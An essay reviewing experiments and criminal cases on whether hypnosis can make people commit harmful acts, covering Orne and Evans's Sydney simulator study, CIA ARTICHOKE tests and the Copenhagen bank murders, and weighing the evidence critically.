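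The more convincingly the experimenter insists, the more reason the volunteer has to think he is safe. Hypnosis does not change this reasoning, though it may mislead the experimenter into thinking he is watching a man obey an order to poison himself. Adding a hypnotic suggestion that the capsule is a vitamin pill, and that it is pink when it is green, would make no difference, because by asking the volunteer to take it, the experimenter has already told him it is harmless.

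The same account can also explain refusals. A person who is merely asked whether they would be willing to pick up a rattlesnake, in a tone suggesting that nobody in their right mind would, has no assurance that it is safe. They will assume the snake is as dangerous as it looks and refuse. Rowland's 42 frightened visitors and Young's recoiling subjects fit this account, which does not involve hypnosis.

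Orne's explanation could be tested, unlike those of Wells and Erickson, which could fit any result. If Orne is right, people who are not hypnotised should also pick up the snake and throw the acid, as long as the experimenter makes it clear that he expects them to.

### Faking hypnosis in Sydney

Orne and Frederick Evans, then a research student at the University of Sydney, tested the prediction there between June and August 1960. Young gave them an unpublished manuscript describing his apparatus and procedure, and they copied both as closely as they could.

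Orne and Evans added a group of *simulators*, people who do not respond to hypnosis and who agree to fake it in front of a hypnotist who does not know who is faking. Evans chose six students who had shown no hypnotic response in at least two long sessions. He told each of them to fool an experienced hypnotist, which he said would be very difficult but was possible. He gave them no training, although each had watched one good subject respond to ordinary suggestions. They did not know that they would have to do anything dangerous. Another six students were excellent hypnotic subjects, who could see things that were not there and forget a whole session afterwards. Orne acted as the hypnotist for all twelve without knowing who was in which group.

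The experimenter's ignorance mattered because someone who knows which subjects are hypnotised will probably speak to them differently without meaning to. Researchers testing a drug avoid the same problem by not knowing which patients have received it. If only the hypnotised subjects complied, there would be some reason to credit hypnosis. If the simulators complied too, the cues in the situation would be enough to explain the behaviour.

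Each session started in a side room, where Orne induced hypnosis, or thought he did. He then led the subject, eyes closed, to a chair in front of a large wooden box. Two lamps hidden inside the box were the only light in the room. The box had a window wide enough to reach through, and a sheet of plate glass could slide silently across it in felt-lined grooves. Several members of the psychology department who doubted that the glass was invisible bruised their knuckles on it.

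Orne suggested that the subject would feel an irresistible urge to do whatever he said. He began with a coin and a piece of chalk, which the subject had to pick up, name and put in a bag. He then moved on to a live gecko and a thin green tree snake, both harmless.

The next snake was a red-bellied black snake, which Orne and Evans say is generally considered one of the two most venomous in Australia. An assistant wearing long, thick X-ray gloves put it in the box. Orne stressed the danger and asked the subject to pick the snake up carefully by its middle. By then the glass was across the window, so anyone who reached for the snake hit the glass.

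The second dangerous task, unlike the first, involved no trick. Orne took away the snake and the screen and poured real fuming nitric acid into a small beaker. The subject watched the acid dissolve a halfpenny for about a minute. Orne then asked the subject to take the coin out with a bare hand, as quickly as possible, and plunge hand and coin into a basin of soapy water.

While Orne washed the subject's hand and blocked the view of the box, the experimenters switched the beaker for an identical one containing a harmless liquid of the same colour. They then removed a partition in the box, and the subject saw Evans sitting at the other end. Orne suggested that the subject was furious with Evans for getting them into such an unpleasant experiment, and told the subject to throw the acid in his face.

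### Who did it

Orne and Evans also tested students who were neither hypnotized nor pretending to be, and varied what Orne appeared to expect. The table shows how many people attempted each dangerous act.

| Group | What the experimenter seemed to expect | Grasp the venomous snake | Take the coin from the acid | Throw the "acid" at Evans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised (6) | Compliance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
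| Simulators (6) | Compliance | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Awake, pressed to comply (6) | Compliance | at least 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Awake, asked as Rowland asked (6) | Refusal | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Awake, without the harmless tasks first (6) | Varied by mistake | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The five compliant hypnotised subjects, awake the next day | Refusal | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Faculty colleagues, asked informally | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

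The first row confirms what Rowland and Young had found. The sixth hypnotised subject became upset at the sight of the gecko, and the experimenters had to stop before she reached the dangerous tasks, so she did not refuse any of them.

All six simulators carried out every task. They seemed more hesitant about the snake than the hypnotised subjects and were less successful at getting the coin out, but they threw the liquid more violently. Some threw the beaker too, while the hypnotised subjects sometimes missed Evans altogether. These observations are less reliable than the counts of who complied, because Evans made them himself and knew who was faking.

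Simulators might have gone further than ordinary volunteers because they were trying to please one experimenter by fooling another. The students Orne pressed while awake had no such reason, since they knew only that they were a comparison group in a study of hypnosis. Five of them did both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake task. Two refusals in so small a group are not much evidence that hypnosis, or pretending to be hypnotised, makes people more willing to do the snake task.

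Orne's manner made a much larger difference. Five out of six waking students took the coin from the acid when he treated compliance as a matter of course, but one out of six did when he asked more or less as Rowland had, as if expecting a refusal. The hypnotised subjects were also far more reluctant when he asked them the next day whether they would be willing to do it again, though they still did not remember having done it. Young had found the same reluctance and attributed it to the absence of hypnosis, but the question had also changed.

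The faculty colleagues refused even the least objectionable task, taking the coin out of the acid, however much the experimenters tried to persuade them. They knew Orne and Evans as colleagues and had not agreed to be subjects in an experiment, so to them this was an ordinary request to put a hand in acid.

### What the subjects thought they were doing

In interviews afterwards, nearly all who had attempted the tasks said they had felt quite safe, though the tasks had disgusted or upset many of them. Orne (1966) adds in *Hypnosis, motivation and compliance* that the waking subjects knew such acts would normally be dangerous, but were convinced that responsible scientists would not let anybody come to harm.

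The subjects had different ideas about the precautions. Some supposed that somebody had milked the snake of its venom or removed its fangs. Some doubted that the acid was real, even as they put a hand in it. Others thought that Evans would duck, that the glass would be back in place, or that he might plunge into a nearby tub of water. One subject decided that Evans was not there and that mirrors had produced his image. Some of these guesses were wrong, but the subjects were right that the experimenters had made the situation safe.

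The students may have made up this explanation afterwards, since someone who has just thrown acid at a person has a strong motive to say he knew it was harmless. But the behaviour of the other groups makes the explanation more believable. If the students had been reckless, or had secretly wanted to hurt Evans, more of them would probably have thrown the acid even when Orne seemed to expect a refusal.

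The hypnotised subjects gave a slightly different account once Orne and Evans had restored their memory of the session. They said that under hypnosis they had felt more passive, had been less disturbed by the experience, and had not worried much about the consequences or the safeguards. So they may have performed the same acts without thinking about safeguards, whereas the waking students decided that there must be some. That would be a mild version of the weakened judgement that Orne had listed among the ways control could increase. It could matter a great deal in a situation with no safeguards, but the Sydney experiment could not detect its effect because every situation in it had safeguards.

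The experiment also does not show that ordinary students will disfigure a man if a professor asks them to. Someone who throws a liquid he believes is harmless at a man he expects to duck has not agreed to injure anyone. Rowland's and Young's subjects may have been in the same position. The experimenters' words strongly influenced subjects in all three laboratories, but mostly because the subjects trusted the experimenter to keep everyone safe.

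### What Sydney left open

Orne and Evans say that their study supports no conclusion about whether hypnosis can produce antisocial behaviour. It shows that Rowland's and Young's experiments do not establish that it can. If all the simulators do something, hypnotised people cannot do it at a higher rate, so the study could not have detected a real effect of hypnosis, even with 600 people instead of six.

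All six simulators did these things, which proves that people will do them without hypnosis. But the groups were too small to show whether hypnotised people are a little more willing than others to grasp a snake, and Orne and Evans did not run any statistical tests. They also chose hypnotised subjects who were unusually responsive to hypnosis, and they recruited students, who may trust experimenters more than most people do.

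Orne knew which waking students were supposed to refuse, so those comparisons were not blind. He and Evans admit that the experimenter could practically decide the result in advance through his manner. But Orne's manner did not always push the results toward their predictions. They expected the students whom Orne asked in Rowland's way to refuse, but three of the six reached for the snake. According to Evans's notes, Orne had often pressed the reluctant groups harder than he intended.

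Orne and Evans left out the coin, chalk and gecko tasks for one waking group of six students, to see whether these harmless tasks had gradually prepared people for the dangerous ones. But they misunderstood each other about whether Orne should expect compliance or refusal, and he treated some of the students quite differently from others. They noticed this only after the study ended, and report the results just for completeness. Three of the six attempted at least one dangerous act, so the harmless tasks were not essential for everybody, but the experiment cannot show how much they helped.

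Orne also tested requests that not everyone carries out. He gave people whose hypnotisability he had already tested a stack of postcards and asked them to mail one back to the laboratory every day. The most hypnotisable people sent no more than the rest. They also tended to arrive later for experiments than people who could hardly be hypnotised, and in a study by his colleague Ronald Shor they chose to tolerate weaker electric shocks.

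These findings count against the idea that good hypnotic subjects are generally eager to please the hypnotist. They are weaker evidence about obedience during hypnosis, because Orne made the postcard request while people were awake. Other researchers tested this more directly by putting very responsive and very unresponsive people through the same relaxing induction and then giving them a motor task. The responsive people did no better, and in several studies they did slightly worse. Orne concluded that hypnosis mainly changes what people perceive and remember, and does not by itself make them more obedient. *Hypnosis and the Law* (Wagstaff, 2008) reports that most researchers no longer believed that hypnosis turns people into automatons, although much of the public still did.

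However, a motor task is very different from a murder, and experimenters can ask only for acts that they have made safe. Because participants know this, Orne and Evans suspected that the question might be impossible to settle by experiment. By 1972 Orne thought that only people who did not realise they were in an experiment could give a valid answer. Some researchers had already tried to hide the experiment from their subjects.

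## Experiments that tried to look like real life

To test whether words can make somebody do serious harm, a researcher needs a participant who believes the harm will be real, but must also make sure that nobody gets hurt. People who know they are in an experiment expect the researcher to keep it safe. If the researcher hides the experiment from them, they cannot consent to it. If the test works, they also have to live with knowing that they would commit a crime when asked. In 1965 Murray expected these ethical limits to make rigorous tests difficult. The same limits constrain studies of persuasive AI.

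Orne suggested a better test in a 1961 chapter on interrogation, which *CIA's Behavior Caper* (Greenfield, 1977) quotes. A carnival hypnotist would ask a volunteer from his show to come back afterwards, hypnotise him again, and suggest that he rob the local jewellery shop and hand over the jewels. The volunteer would have no professor to trust, and he could see what the hypnotist stood to gain. But to learn what hypnosis added, the hypnotist would also have to ask similar volunteers just as insistently without hypnotising them. Even if the researcher warned the jeweller and the police, each volunteer who complied would believe he had committed a robbery.

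### A lawyer in a public place

The American psychologist Milton Kline ran an experiment roughly like this in the 1950s. A lawyer who had volunteered for a study of the legal implications of hypnosis exposed himself under hypnosis in what looked like a public place. The police had helped Kline keep the public out, presumably without the lawyer's knowledge. Only some hypnotists could get him to do it.

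Orne called this the most compelling clinical experiment on the question. A lawyer had a lot to lose from an arrest for indecency, but this one knew that he was in a study about hypnosis and the law. The researchers had made arrangements with the police, and he could have guessed that.

If hypnosis alone had compelled the lawyer, it should not have mattered who hypnotised him. Wells would have said that the unsuccessful hypnotists had not hypnotised him deeply enough. Orne thought the result depended on hypnosis but also on the hypnotist's attitude and existing relationship with the lawyer. To separate these influences, a hypnotist who had succeeded would have to make the same request while the lawyer was awake, and Orne mentions no such trial. So the experiment suggests that it matters who asks, at least for one man, but it cannot show whether hypnosis added anything.

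### Heroin, a flag and a Bible

In studies published in 1972 and 1973, the psychologists Coe, Kobayashi and Howard asked students to take part in what appeared to be an illegal drug sale. A drug sale is easier to fake than an acid attack, because nobody has to get hurt for it to look real. It also poses a threat that a laboratory snake does not, because the student may doubt that a psychologist could get him out of trouble with the police.

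*Hypnosis and Will* (Heap, 2025) discusses experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers asked subjects to deal heroin or commit other crimes and offensive acts. Many hypnotised subjects complied, but people pretending to be hypnotised did so at similar rates. Heap gives no separate figures for the heroin dealing, and he does not think these were very good experiments, partly because of the ethical difficulties. On his account, hypnosis had no noticeable effect beyond that of the request itself, though small studies could easily miss a modest effect.

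It is unclear whether the students who agreed thought the sale was real. If they did, they were willing to deal in heroin because a researcher asked them to, which would be alarming with or without hypnosis. If they suspected that the researchers had staged it, they were in the same position as the students in Sydney who threw "acid" at a man they expected to duck.

In 1975 Levitt and his colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking highly hypnotisable people and simulators to cut up an American flag and mutilate a Bible. These acts would physically hurt no one, but the damage would be real, and no safeguard could prevent it.

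A quarter of Levitt's subjects refused at least one of the two requests. This was a useful correction to Orne, who had written that the experimental situation seemed to rule out refusing a request as inappropriate. The refusals also made the test more sensitive than the one in Sydney, where every simulator had complied, because they left room for hypnosis to make a difference. But according to Heap, the simulators in these studies obeyed as often as the hypnotised subjects did.

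Levitt and his colleagues drew no conclusion about the power of hypnosis. They argued only that researchers could use objectionable acts to test it, which seems right. But such acts are very different from violence. A devout person might refuse to damage a Bible more firmly than he would refuse to throw a liquid he thought was harmless, and plenty of people who would cut up a flag would never hurt anyone. The subjects also knew the destruction was real, but the professor's presence may have persuaded some of them that it had a good purpose.

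Heap says that some hypnotists are unimpressed by these studies and insist that better hypnotists, including themselves, could make subjects obey. Wells made the same argument earlier, and it still lacks a comparison with how the same people behave when awake.

### The secretary and the pistol

In the 1950s the CIA was willing to consider experiments that no university could allow. Its secret ARTICHOKE programme looked for ways to get information from people against their will, using drugs, hypnosis and isolation. Its head, Morse Allen, took a four-day course with a stage hypnotist in 1951, then practised on CIA secretaries who stayed after work. Marks's *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* reports that Allen got them to hand secret files to strangers, steal from each other and start fires. The book draws on records that Marks had sued the agency to obtain. Its title comes from a 1959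 novel about a soldier whom Communists turn into an assassin by hypnosis.

Allen's best-known test took place on 10 February 1954. He hypnotised one secretary and told her to stay asleep. He then told a second hypnotised secretary, who had earlier said she was afraid of guns, to do everything she could to wake her colleague. If she failed, he told her, she would be so enraged that she would not hesitate to kill, and she was to pick up a pistol and fire it at the sleeping woman. *C.I.A. tests shake hypnotism theory*, a 1978 newspaper report, quotes the agency's record that she followed these suggestions "to the letter". The gun was an unloaded air pistol. Afterwards both women said they remembered nothing, and the one who had fired refused even to take the gun and denied ever using it.

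In this experiment, as in Rowland's with the rattlesnake, hypnosis was not the only difference between the two conditions. Under hypnosis, Allen gave her a reason to be angry and told her that she would shoot. When she was awake, he only held out the gun, so her refusal doesn't show that hypnosis made the difference.

The setting also gave her good reason to think the shooting was pretend. According to the CIA's *Hypnotic Experimentation and Research, 10 February 1954*, the hypnotist had planned to spend the evening on colour blindness, blindness and intoxication. Two more volunteers came than he expected, so he began by taking questions, partly to spot anyone who was analysing her own progress too critically. One woman doubted whether there was any point in coming again. Volunteers used to evenings like this probably saw firing a pistol at a colleague as another hypnotic feat.

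Marks reports that Allen thought he had proved only that an impressionable young volunteer would obey a legitimate authority, and that she may have sensed nothing terrible would happen. She presumably trusted both Allen and the CIA not to let her do wrong. Orne made much the same objection to the university experiments several years later. It also applies to the stolen files, since a CIA official told the secretaries to break the agency's security rules.

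### The assassin the CIA did not send

A few weeks before the pistol test, the ARTICHOKE team considered a plan in which the subject would not know he was in an experiment. Unredacted's *Project ARTICHOKE, or the CIA Attempt to Create a Manchurian Candidate* (2010) quotes a memo about the plan, dated 22 January 1954. The question was whether the agency could make a man attempt an assassination involuntarily. The man was a foreigner who had once worked with the CIA but no longer cooperated. The target would be a prominent politician or, if necessary, an American official, although somebody added by hand that the attempt would be "simulated only".

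The team would have one social occasion to drug the man's drink, hypnotise him and give him his instructions. His government would arrest him after the attempt, which would get him out of the CIA's way. This plan met Orne's condition that the subject must not see the situation as an experiment, but it involved drugging a man without his consent and setting him up for prison. It would still have been a poor test, because the team had nobody to compare him with. The planners also thought it mattered little to the project whether he attempted the assassination.

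The memo concluded that the plan would probably fail because the man would be an unwitting subject, the team could reach him only socially, and it would have almost no physical control or custody of him. Allen thought that preparing someone for such a task would take months. If the ARTICHOKE team had believed that hypnosis could turn a stranger into an automaton, one evening might have seemed enough. The team nevertheless offered to try if headquarters gave the order. Marks says that the operation never took place. UPI (1979) reported that the CIA said it had carried out none of its assassination plans and that its mind-control plans were purely hypothetical.

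Allen spent the spring and summer of 1954 asking for permission to run what he called "terminal experiments". In one version, the CIA would hypnotise an agent in a friendly country and then secretly tip off the local police that he was a dangerous communist. The agency could then see whether his hypnotic amnesia survived interrogation and torture. He would fear for his life, with good reason. An official abroad, probably the CIA's station chief in the country, had second thoughts, and the tests apparently never began. At the end of the year the agency gave the research to the team that ran MKULTRA, its larger programme on controlling behaviour.

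MKULTRA passed most of its hypnosis work to Alden Sears, a doctoral student who experimented on other students. By 1957, Sears had written that the remaining experiments "could not be handled in the University situation", and he did not want to run them himself.

John Gittinger, who managed MKULTRA's hypnosis research, told Marks that predictable, absolute control of a particular person was impossible. Although he had every reason to want hypnosis to add influence, he thought it had no use for this purpose, because other methods worked just as well on people who could be hypnotised and hypnosis did nothing with the rest. A colleague made the more practical objection that an agent who followed a programme exactly would be helpless when something unexpected happened, while one who could make his own choices would no longer be under control.

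People in and around the CIA disagreed about whether hypnosis could make someone act against their wishes. Kline, who had run the experiment with the lawyer, was an unpaid consultant to the agency's hypnosis research. He told Marks that some hypnotists could create a programmed assassin, though not consistently. Whalley's *The CIA's use of hypnosis* quotes an agency author of the 1950s who distrusted academic experts because he had seen responses that they called impossible. Whalley found plenty of enthusiasm in the documents but little effort to look for other explanations. Deshere doubted that hypnosis could make people do forbidden things against their wishes, but admitted that nobody had done the crucial experiments.

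The CIA may have secretly run some of these experiments. In 1960 its Counterintelligence Staff began a programme of field experiments meant to hypnotise unwitting people quickly, give them lasting amnesia and plant suggestions they would carry out later. The agency released nothing about field tests of the amnesia or the planted suggestions. In the one test it disclosed, in Mexico City in 1963, two officers tipped a suspected double agent back in his chair, but the hypnotist who was supposed to rush in froze. One former MKULTRA official gave Marks many reasons to believe that the agency never tried to create a hypnotised assassin, but acknowledged that he did not know. The available record contains no successes, but it is too incomplete to show that every attempt failed.

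### Who paid for the Sydney experiment

The CIA also paid for research by one of the leading sceptics. It channelled money through the Human Ecology Fund, which helped fund Orne and Evans's Sydney study. Greenfield calls the fund the agency's key means of sponsoring basic research in psychology, sociology and anthropology from the mid-1950s to the mid-1960s. It began at Cornell University's medical college as a society that studied how Chinese and Soviet interrogators treated prisoners. In 1956 a CIA committee proposed separating it from the university so that it could commission research elsewhere.

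The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Grants Funded Hypnosis Research* reports that Orne said his hypnosis project in Boston had unwittingly received about $30,000 from the CIA through the fund. He said that none of his funders had constrained the research and that he had never done a classified experiment. Harvard's lawyer examined his papers and concluded that the work was not improper.

The evidence that Orne did not know about the CIA's involvement is mostly his own word. The psychologist Carl Rogers, who sat on the fund's board, believed that its money came from intelligence sources. But the sociologist Jay Schulman, who took the fund's money for a study of Hungarian revolutionaries, said that nobody had told him about the CIA, so Orne's ignorance is plausible. However, Orne had written his chapter on hypnosis in interrogation at the fund's request, which might have made him wonder who was interested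 in the subject.

There is no sign that the CIA influenced the Sydney results, though an agency trying to control people might want the public to believe that hypnosis does not work. Another laboratory could check the main finding with its own simulators, without having to trust Orne's motives. Inside the agency, where he had no need to reassure the public, Gittinger also came to think that hypnosis added nothing useful. The funding is still a good reason to examine closely how Orne treated the different groups, which he and Evans had already admitted was a weakness.

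### Three hypnotists in therapy

In 1972 Kline published accounts from three hypnotists who had come into therapy and told how they had used hypnosis on other people. One was a doctor who had sex with women he was treating, and another was a student who sexually abused young children. The harm was real and happened outside any experiment, so these victims had no reason to believe that an experimenter had made the situation safe.

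The third hypnotist, also a doctor, had suggested to a patient that she stop eating between meals. She kept snacking, and he was furious. He then suggested that she would kill her pet dog if she went on ignoring his commands. She snacked again, killed the dog and had a psychotic episode.

Orne accepted that these cases were compelling, but he did not think they showed what hypnosis had contributed. Doctors have sexually exploited patients without hypnosis, and adults have abused children without it. He suspected that the woman with the dog had been provoking her doctor by disobeying him, and that she took his anger as a threat to stop seeing her. Orne thought she might have done the same with an equally reckless doctor who had never heard of hypnosis.

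Orne was again guessing at one person's motives, but she did not behave like an automaton, since she repeatedly ignored a harmless suggestion and then carried out a terrible one. The published story also comes from what the doctor told his therapist, and he had his own reasons for believing in his power over patients.

Orne thought this belief was itself dangerous, because a hypnotist who thinks he controls people may demand things he would not otherwise dare to ask for. Hypnosis could then lead to harm by changing what the hypnotist was willing to say, even if it made nobody more obedient. In the case of the dog, the doctor's words very probably mattered, since he had named the act and the occasion for it. But nobody can say whether the same words from him would have been enough without the hypnosis.

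## The Copenhagen bank murders and two German cases

In 1951 Palle Hardrup shot two people dead in a Copenhagen bank. A court later found that Bjørn Schouw Nielsen had used hypnosis, among other means, to bring the crime about. In the late 1940s the two men had shared cell 303 of Horsens State Prison, in Denmark, where they stayed up at night hypnotising each other. Both were serving sentences for helping the German occupiers during the war. Hardrup, the younger man, had belonged to the HIPO, a widely hated auxiliary police force, and Nielsen had served briefly on the Eastern Front with a volunteer corps. Few cases come so close to the genuine hypnotic crime that the Salpêtrière doctors had challenged Liégeois to show them.

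Much of the detail comes from Paul Reiter, a psychiatrist who examined Hardrup and published a book about him in 1958. In *A book review of Reiter, P.J. M.D., Antisocial or criminal acts*, Orne (1960) retells the story and attacks Reiter's explanation.

### The guardian spirit

Hardrup was disillusioned and depressed in prison, and Nielsen's claims to occult knowledge fascinated him. Nielsen put him into deep hypnosis and taught him that salvation lay in giving up material things. Then Nielsen went into a trance, and a guardian spirit called X appeared to speak through him. X told Hardrup that this life was his last reincarnation and that he would be damned for ever unless he obeyed completely. Eventually Hardrup believed that Nielsen's words came from X whether or not Nielsen was in a trance. Sometimes he saw and heard X when Nielsen was not there.

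The orders from the spirit, X, tended to suit Nielsen. Hardrup cut off contact with everyone else, gave Nielsen his watch and became a vegetarian, so Nielsen ate both men's meat rations. X also gave Hardrup a mission to unite Scandinavia. During their sessions Nielsen had him practise crimes in his imagination, including the murder of his mother. The reasoning was that someone with such a mission was exempt from ordinary morality and had to be capable of anything that would further the mission.

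The prison paroled Hardrup in 1949, and the experiments continued after both men were free. In Reiter's version, Nielsen introduced Hardrup to a young woman, told him to marry her, and ordered him to let Nielsen have sex with her before the wedding. She resisted until Hardrup said he would not marry her otherwise. Afterwards Hardrup handed over most of his wages. But Frederik Strand, the head of the Danish Police Museum, tells Lindblad in *Hypnosemordene*, a podcast from the National Museum of Denmark, that Hardrup was married and living quietly in a small flat until he met Nielsen again. The discrepancy matters because the arranged marriage is one of the strongest signs that Nielsen controlled Hardrup's life.

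The two men also founded a political party with a well-known former Nazi, Ejner Vaaben. The party was partly socialist and partly a revival of Nazi ideas, and it needed money. In 1950 Hardrup carried out a carefully planned bank robbery and gave the proceeds to Nielsen.

### Two deaths and a new story

On the morning of 29 March 1951, Hardrup put on a boiler suit and ski goggles and cycled through the snow to a bank on Nørrebrogade, in Copenhagen. He fired a shot into the ceiling and told the staff to fill his bag with money. When the cashier hesitated for a few seconds, Hardrup shot him, then turned round and shot the branch manager. He cycled to a nearby street, went into a stairwell and sat there until the police arrived.

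Hardrup calmly admitted everything but said a guardian spirit had made him do it. The psychiatrist Max Schmidt diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. Nielsen had telephoned the police the day after the shootings to say that the bicycle was his.

In early 1952 Hardrup withdrew his first account and said the guardian spirit was really Nielsen. This led to a second psychiatric examination, which rejected the diagnosis of schizophrenia and concluded that Nielsen had influenced Hardrup, partly by hypnosis.

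Hardrup did not invent the hypnosis after his arrest, although a man facing trial for two murders has an obvious reason to blame a friend. About forty prisoners and guards from Horsens gave statements about Nielsen's hold over him there, and Hardrup had told several fellow inmates at the time that Nielsen regularly hypnotised him. Nielsen admitted hypnotising him but denied ever using hypnosis to arrange the robbery, saying that his abilities did not extend that far. He accepted that he might bear some moral responsibility, because he had told Hardrup that the party needed the money. The dispute was therefore about what Nielsen had suggested during the sessions, where only he and Hardrup had been present.

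Hardrup also made claims that are much harder to believe. He said that Nielsen still controlled him, and that crosses marked around the police headquarters put him back into a hypnotic state. The authorities were worried enough to place policemen between the two men in court so that they could not look each other in the eye. If Hardrup's claim about the crosses was false, his other claims about what Nielsen had done to him could be false too, whether he was lying or mistaken.

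### Reiter's claim that hypnosis was indispensable

Reiter accepted that Nielsen had used several kinds of influence, but concluded that "without hypnosis all the other influences would have been in vain". He believed that Nielsen had systematically changed Hardrup's character and created a second personality in him. He warned that a skilful hypnotist could turn somebody into a tool for serious crimes without much risk of being caught.

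Reiter could not apply the added-influence test to this claim because he did not know what Hardrup would have done with the same friend, politics and years in prison but without the trances. The investigators staged hypnosis experiments with both men in front of observers, but these could show only that Hardrup was easy to hypnotise.

Orne first objected to Reiter's evidence. Reiter had hardly any contact with Nielsen and relied almost entirely on police evidence and on what Hardrup told him under hypnosis. He trusted Hardrup's statements because they agreed with the other evidence and because he had suggested to Hardrup that lying would be impossible. Orne accepted only the first reason, because people can resist hypnotic suggestions, including one that they cannot lie. But police evidence could hardly confirm the wording of a suggestion given in a cell at night, even if it could confirm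 a friendship or a robbery.

One of Nielsen's suggestions had clearly failed. He had repeatedly told Hardrup that nobody else would be able to hypnotise him, but Reiter did. Orne also thought it odd that Reiter portrayed Nielsen as a criminal mastermind while reporting that Nielsen had low average intelligence and Hardrup had high intelligence. This is a weaker point, because less intelligent people do sometimes dominate more intelligent ones. But Reiter had barely looked into Nielsen's personality, so he was poorly placed to explain how Nielsen had dominated Hardrup.

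Orne attributed the case to a delusion that the two men shared. He thought hypnosis hid Hardrup's motives from Hardrup himself and let him feel that he was not responsible, but that he could have done the same things without it. Orne also saw signs of homosexual attraction, a common guess among psychiatrists of his day that adds little to the explanation. He later acknowledged that nobody had established whether Nielsen believed in the mission or only wanted the money. If Nielsen was a fraud, the two men did not share a delusion.

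Hardrup probably didn't need to be in a trance to obey Nielsen. By the end, he followed Nielsen's orders while wide awake and heard the spirit when he was alone. Hypnosis may have helped earlier to convince him that the spirit existed. But mediums have convinced many people, without hypnosis, that spirits speak through them, so hypnosis may not have been necessary for that either.

I would be wrong to treat Hardrup as a blank slate in any case.

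Hardrup had carried a gun in the HIPO and taken part in exchanges of fire during the occupation. Strand told Lindblad that people tend to forget this, and he finds it strange that the trial presented Hardrup as an innocent. Strand thinks that Hardrup had spent his life looking for a meaning, found it first in the mystical side of Nazism and then in the new party, and robbed the bank because the party needed money. On this view, Hardrup at least half wanted to commit the robbery. The killings came after a few seconds' delay at the counter, and look more like an armed robbery going wrong than a man carrying out a detailed command.

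Still, Nielsen's words probably made a large difference. Even by his own account, he told a devoted follower that their cause needed money, and the follower then robbed a bank. No one has proven that the hypnosis added anything to several years of talk between two close friends.

### What the Danish court decided

Orne wrote in 1962 that the courts had refused to comment on whether hypnosis was the basis for Hardrup's behaviour. Ten years later he praised the court for having "wisely refused to rule" on whether hypnosis had played a causal part. He said the court had convicted Nielsen as an accomplice and treated Hardrup as mentally deranged.

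The official record contradicts him. Nielsen complained about his trial to the European human rights bodies in Strasbourg, and the Committee of Ministers' *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961) sets out the grounds of his conviction. The Danish courts had sentenced him to life imprisonment for planning and instigating both robberies and the two murders "by various means including hypnosis". Lindblad describes the 1954 verdict in much the same way. The court had therefore not shown the restraint about hypnosis that Orne praised.

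Orne is right on the narrower point that a conviction for using various means does not show which of them were necessary. The court could reach it without deciding whether Hardrup would have robbed the bank anyway. Reiter's claim that the other influences would have been in vain goes well beyond that wording. Denmark's Medico-Legal Council, which advises the courts, at first said that it could neither confirm nor dispute Reiter's theory. In December 1956 it moved closer to his view, finding that another person's influence, which in this case involved hypnosis, had seriously disturbed Hardrup's mind.

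Nielsen complained to the European Commission of Human Rights in Strasbourg that the authorities had not told him the accusation in enough detail and that his trial was unfair. The Commission unanimously rejected both complaints, and the Committee of Ministers agreed in October 1961 that Denmark had not violated the Convention. Both bodies judged the fairness of the proceedings, so their decisions do not settle whether the psychiatric evidence was sound.

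The court ordered Hardrup into indefinite detention rather than freeing him as Nielsen's helpless instrument. Both men were released in 1967.

### The healer on the train

Two German cases resemble the Danish one. In the Heidelberg case, which Mayer described in a 1937 book, a young countrywoman met a man on a train who said he was a healer and offered to treat her vague aches. Over several years he took a lot of money from her for the treatment, had sex with her and got her to have sex with his friends. She also repeatedly tried to kill her husband, and said that the healer had ordered her to do so through posthypnotic suggestions, which are instructions given under hypnosis for the person to carry out later.

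A court convicted the healer of larceny and of practising medicine without a licence. Orne points out that these convictions do not require hypnosis. Patients pay people they believe are healers, and a woman plotting with her lover to kill her husband is not an unusual crime. Only her own statements linked the attempts to hypnotic suggestions, and Mayer did not include a psychiatric assessment of the healer.

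Orne's comparison with an ordinary love affair is slightly hasty. A lover does not usually charge for treatment or pass a woman on to his friends, so the healer seems to have had unusual control over her. But swindlers and pimps have exploited people this badly without hypnosis, and the sexual exploitation and the payments are weak evidence of who first thought of killing the husband.

### The schoolteacher's elbow

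The other German case began in 1921, when a talkative man of 38 started visiting his neighbour every day. The neighbour was a shy schoolteacher of 25 who lived far from home and had recently lost his father. The older man did the teacher favours and told him long stories that made him drowsy. According to Kröner, the doctor who later examined the teacher, the older man was eventually hypnotising him without his knowledge. The older man extracted money from the teacher over five years.

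To test his power, the neighbour supposedly gave the teacher a posthypnotic suggestion to shoot himself in the left hand at a given signal. The teacher shot himself in the left elbow instead and experienced it as an accident. The neighbour then demanded larger sums and moved on to insurance fraud, stealing the teacher's belongings and having him claim for them with exaggerated lists. Finally, he suggested that the teacher confess to the crimes.

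The teacher did confess, the neighbour accused him of devising everything, and a court convicted him. After his arrest, a prison warder mentioned that the neighbour had boasted of controlling him by hypnosis. The teacher pieced incidents together and became convinced this was true. The authorities did not believe that a coarse, uneducated man could have controlled an educated one. After many appeals, the teacher reached Kröner, who hypnotised him, and under hypnosis he recalled all the earlier sessions.

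Orne found this in some ways the most convincing of the three cases. He could explain the fraud, because many people think cheating an insurance company is fairly harmless, and the teacher was a lonely man attached to an older one. For the shooting, he considered whether the teacher had wanted to punish himself or escape from something, but found neither explanation fully convincing. He thought the report, if accurate, was strong evidence that hypnosis could get someone to injure himself when persuasion would have failed.

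The order in which the story emerged casts doubt on it. The teacher thought the shooting was an accident until somebody told him about the neighbour's boast. He then had a theory that explained his misfortunes and might clear his name, and he "remembered" the suggestion only when a doctor hypnotised him to look for it. Orne warned that people under hypnosis often fill gaps with invented memories without realising it, and can also lie deliberately. The simplest alternative is that the shooting was an accident, which would also explain why he hit his elbow when the order was supposedly to shoot his hand.

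The boast is the best evidence on the other side, since the neighbour made it before the teacher suspected anything. It suggests that some hypnosis took place, or at least that the neighbour thought it had. But in Orne's account of the boast, the neighbour did not mention a gun. If the neighbour had described the test to somebody before the shot, the case would be very hard to dismiss.

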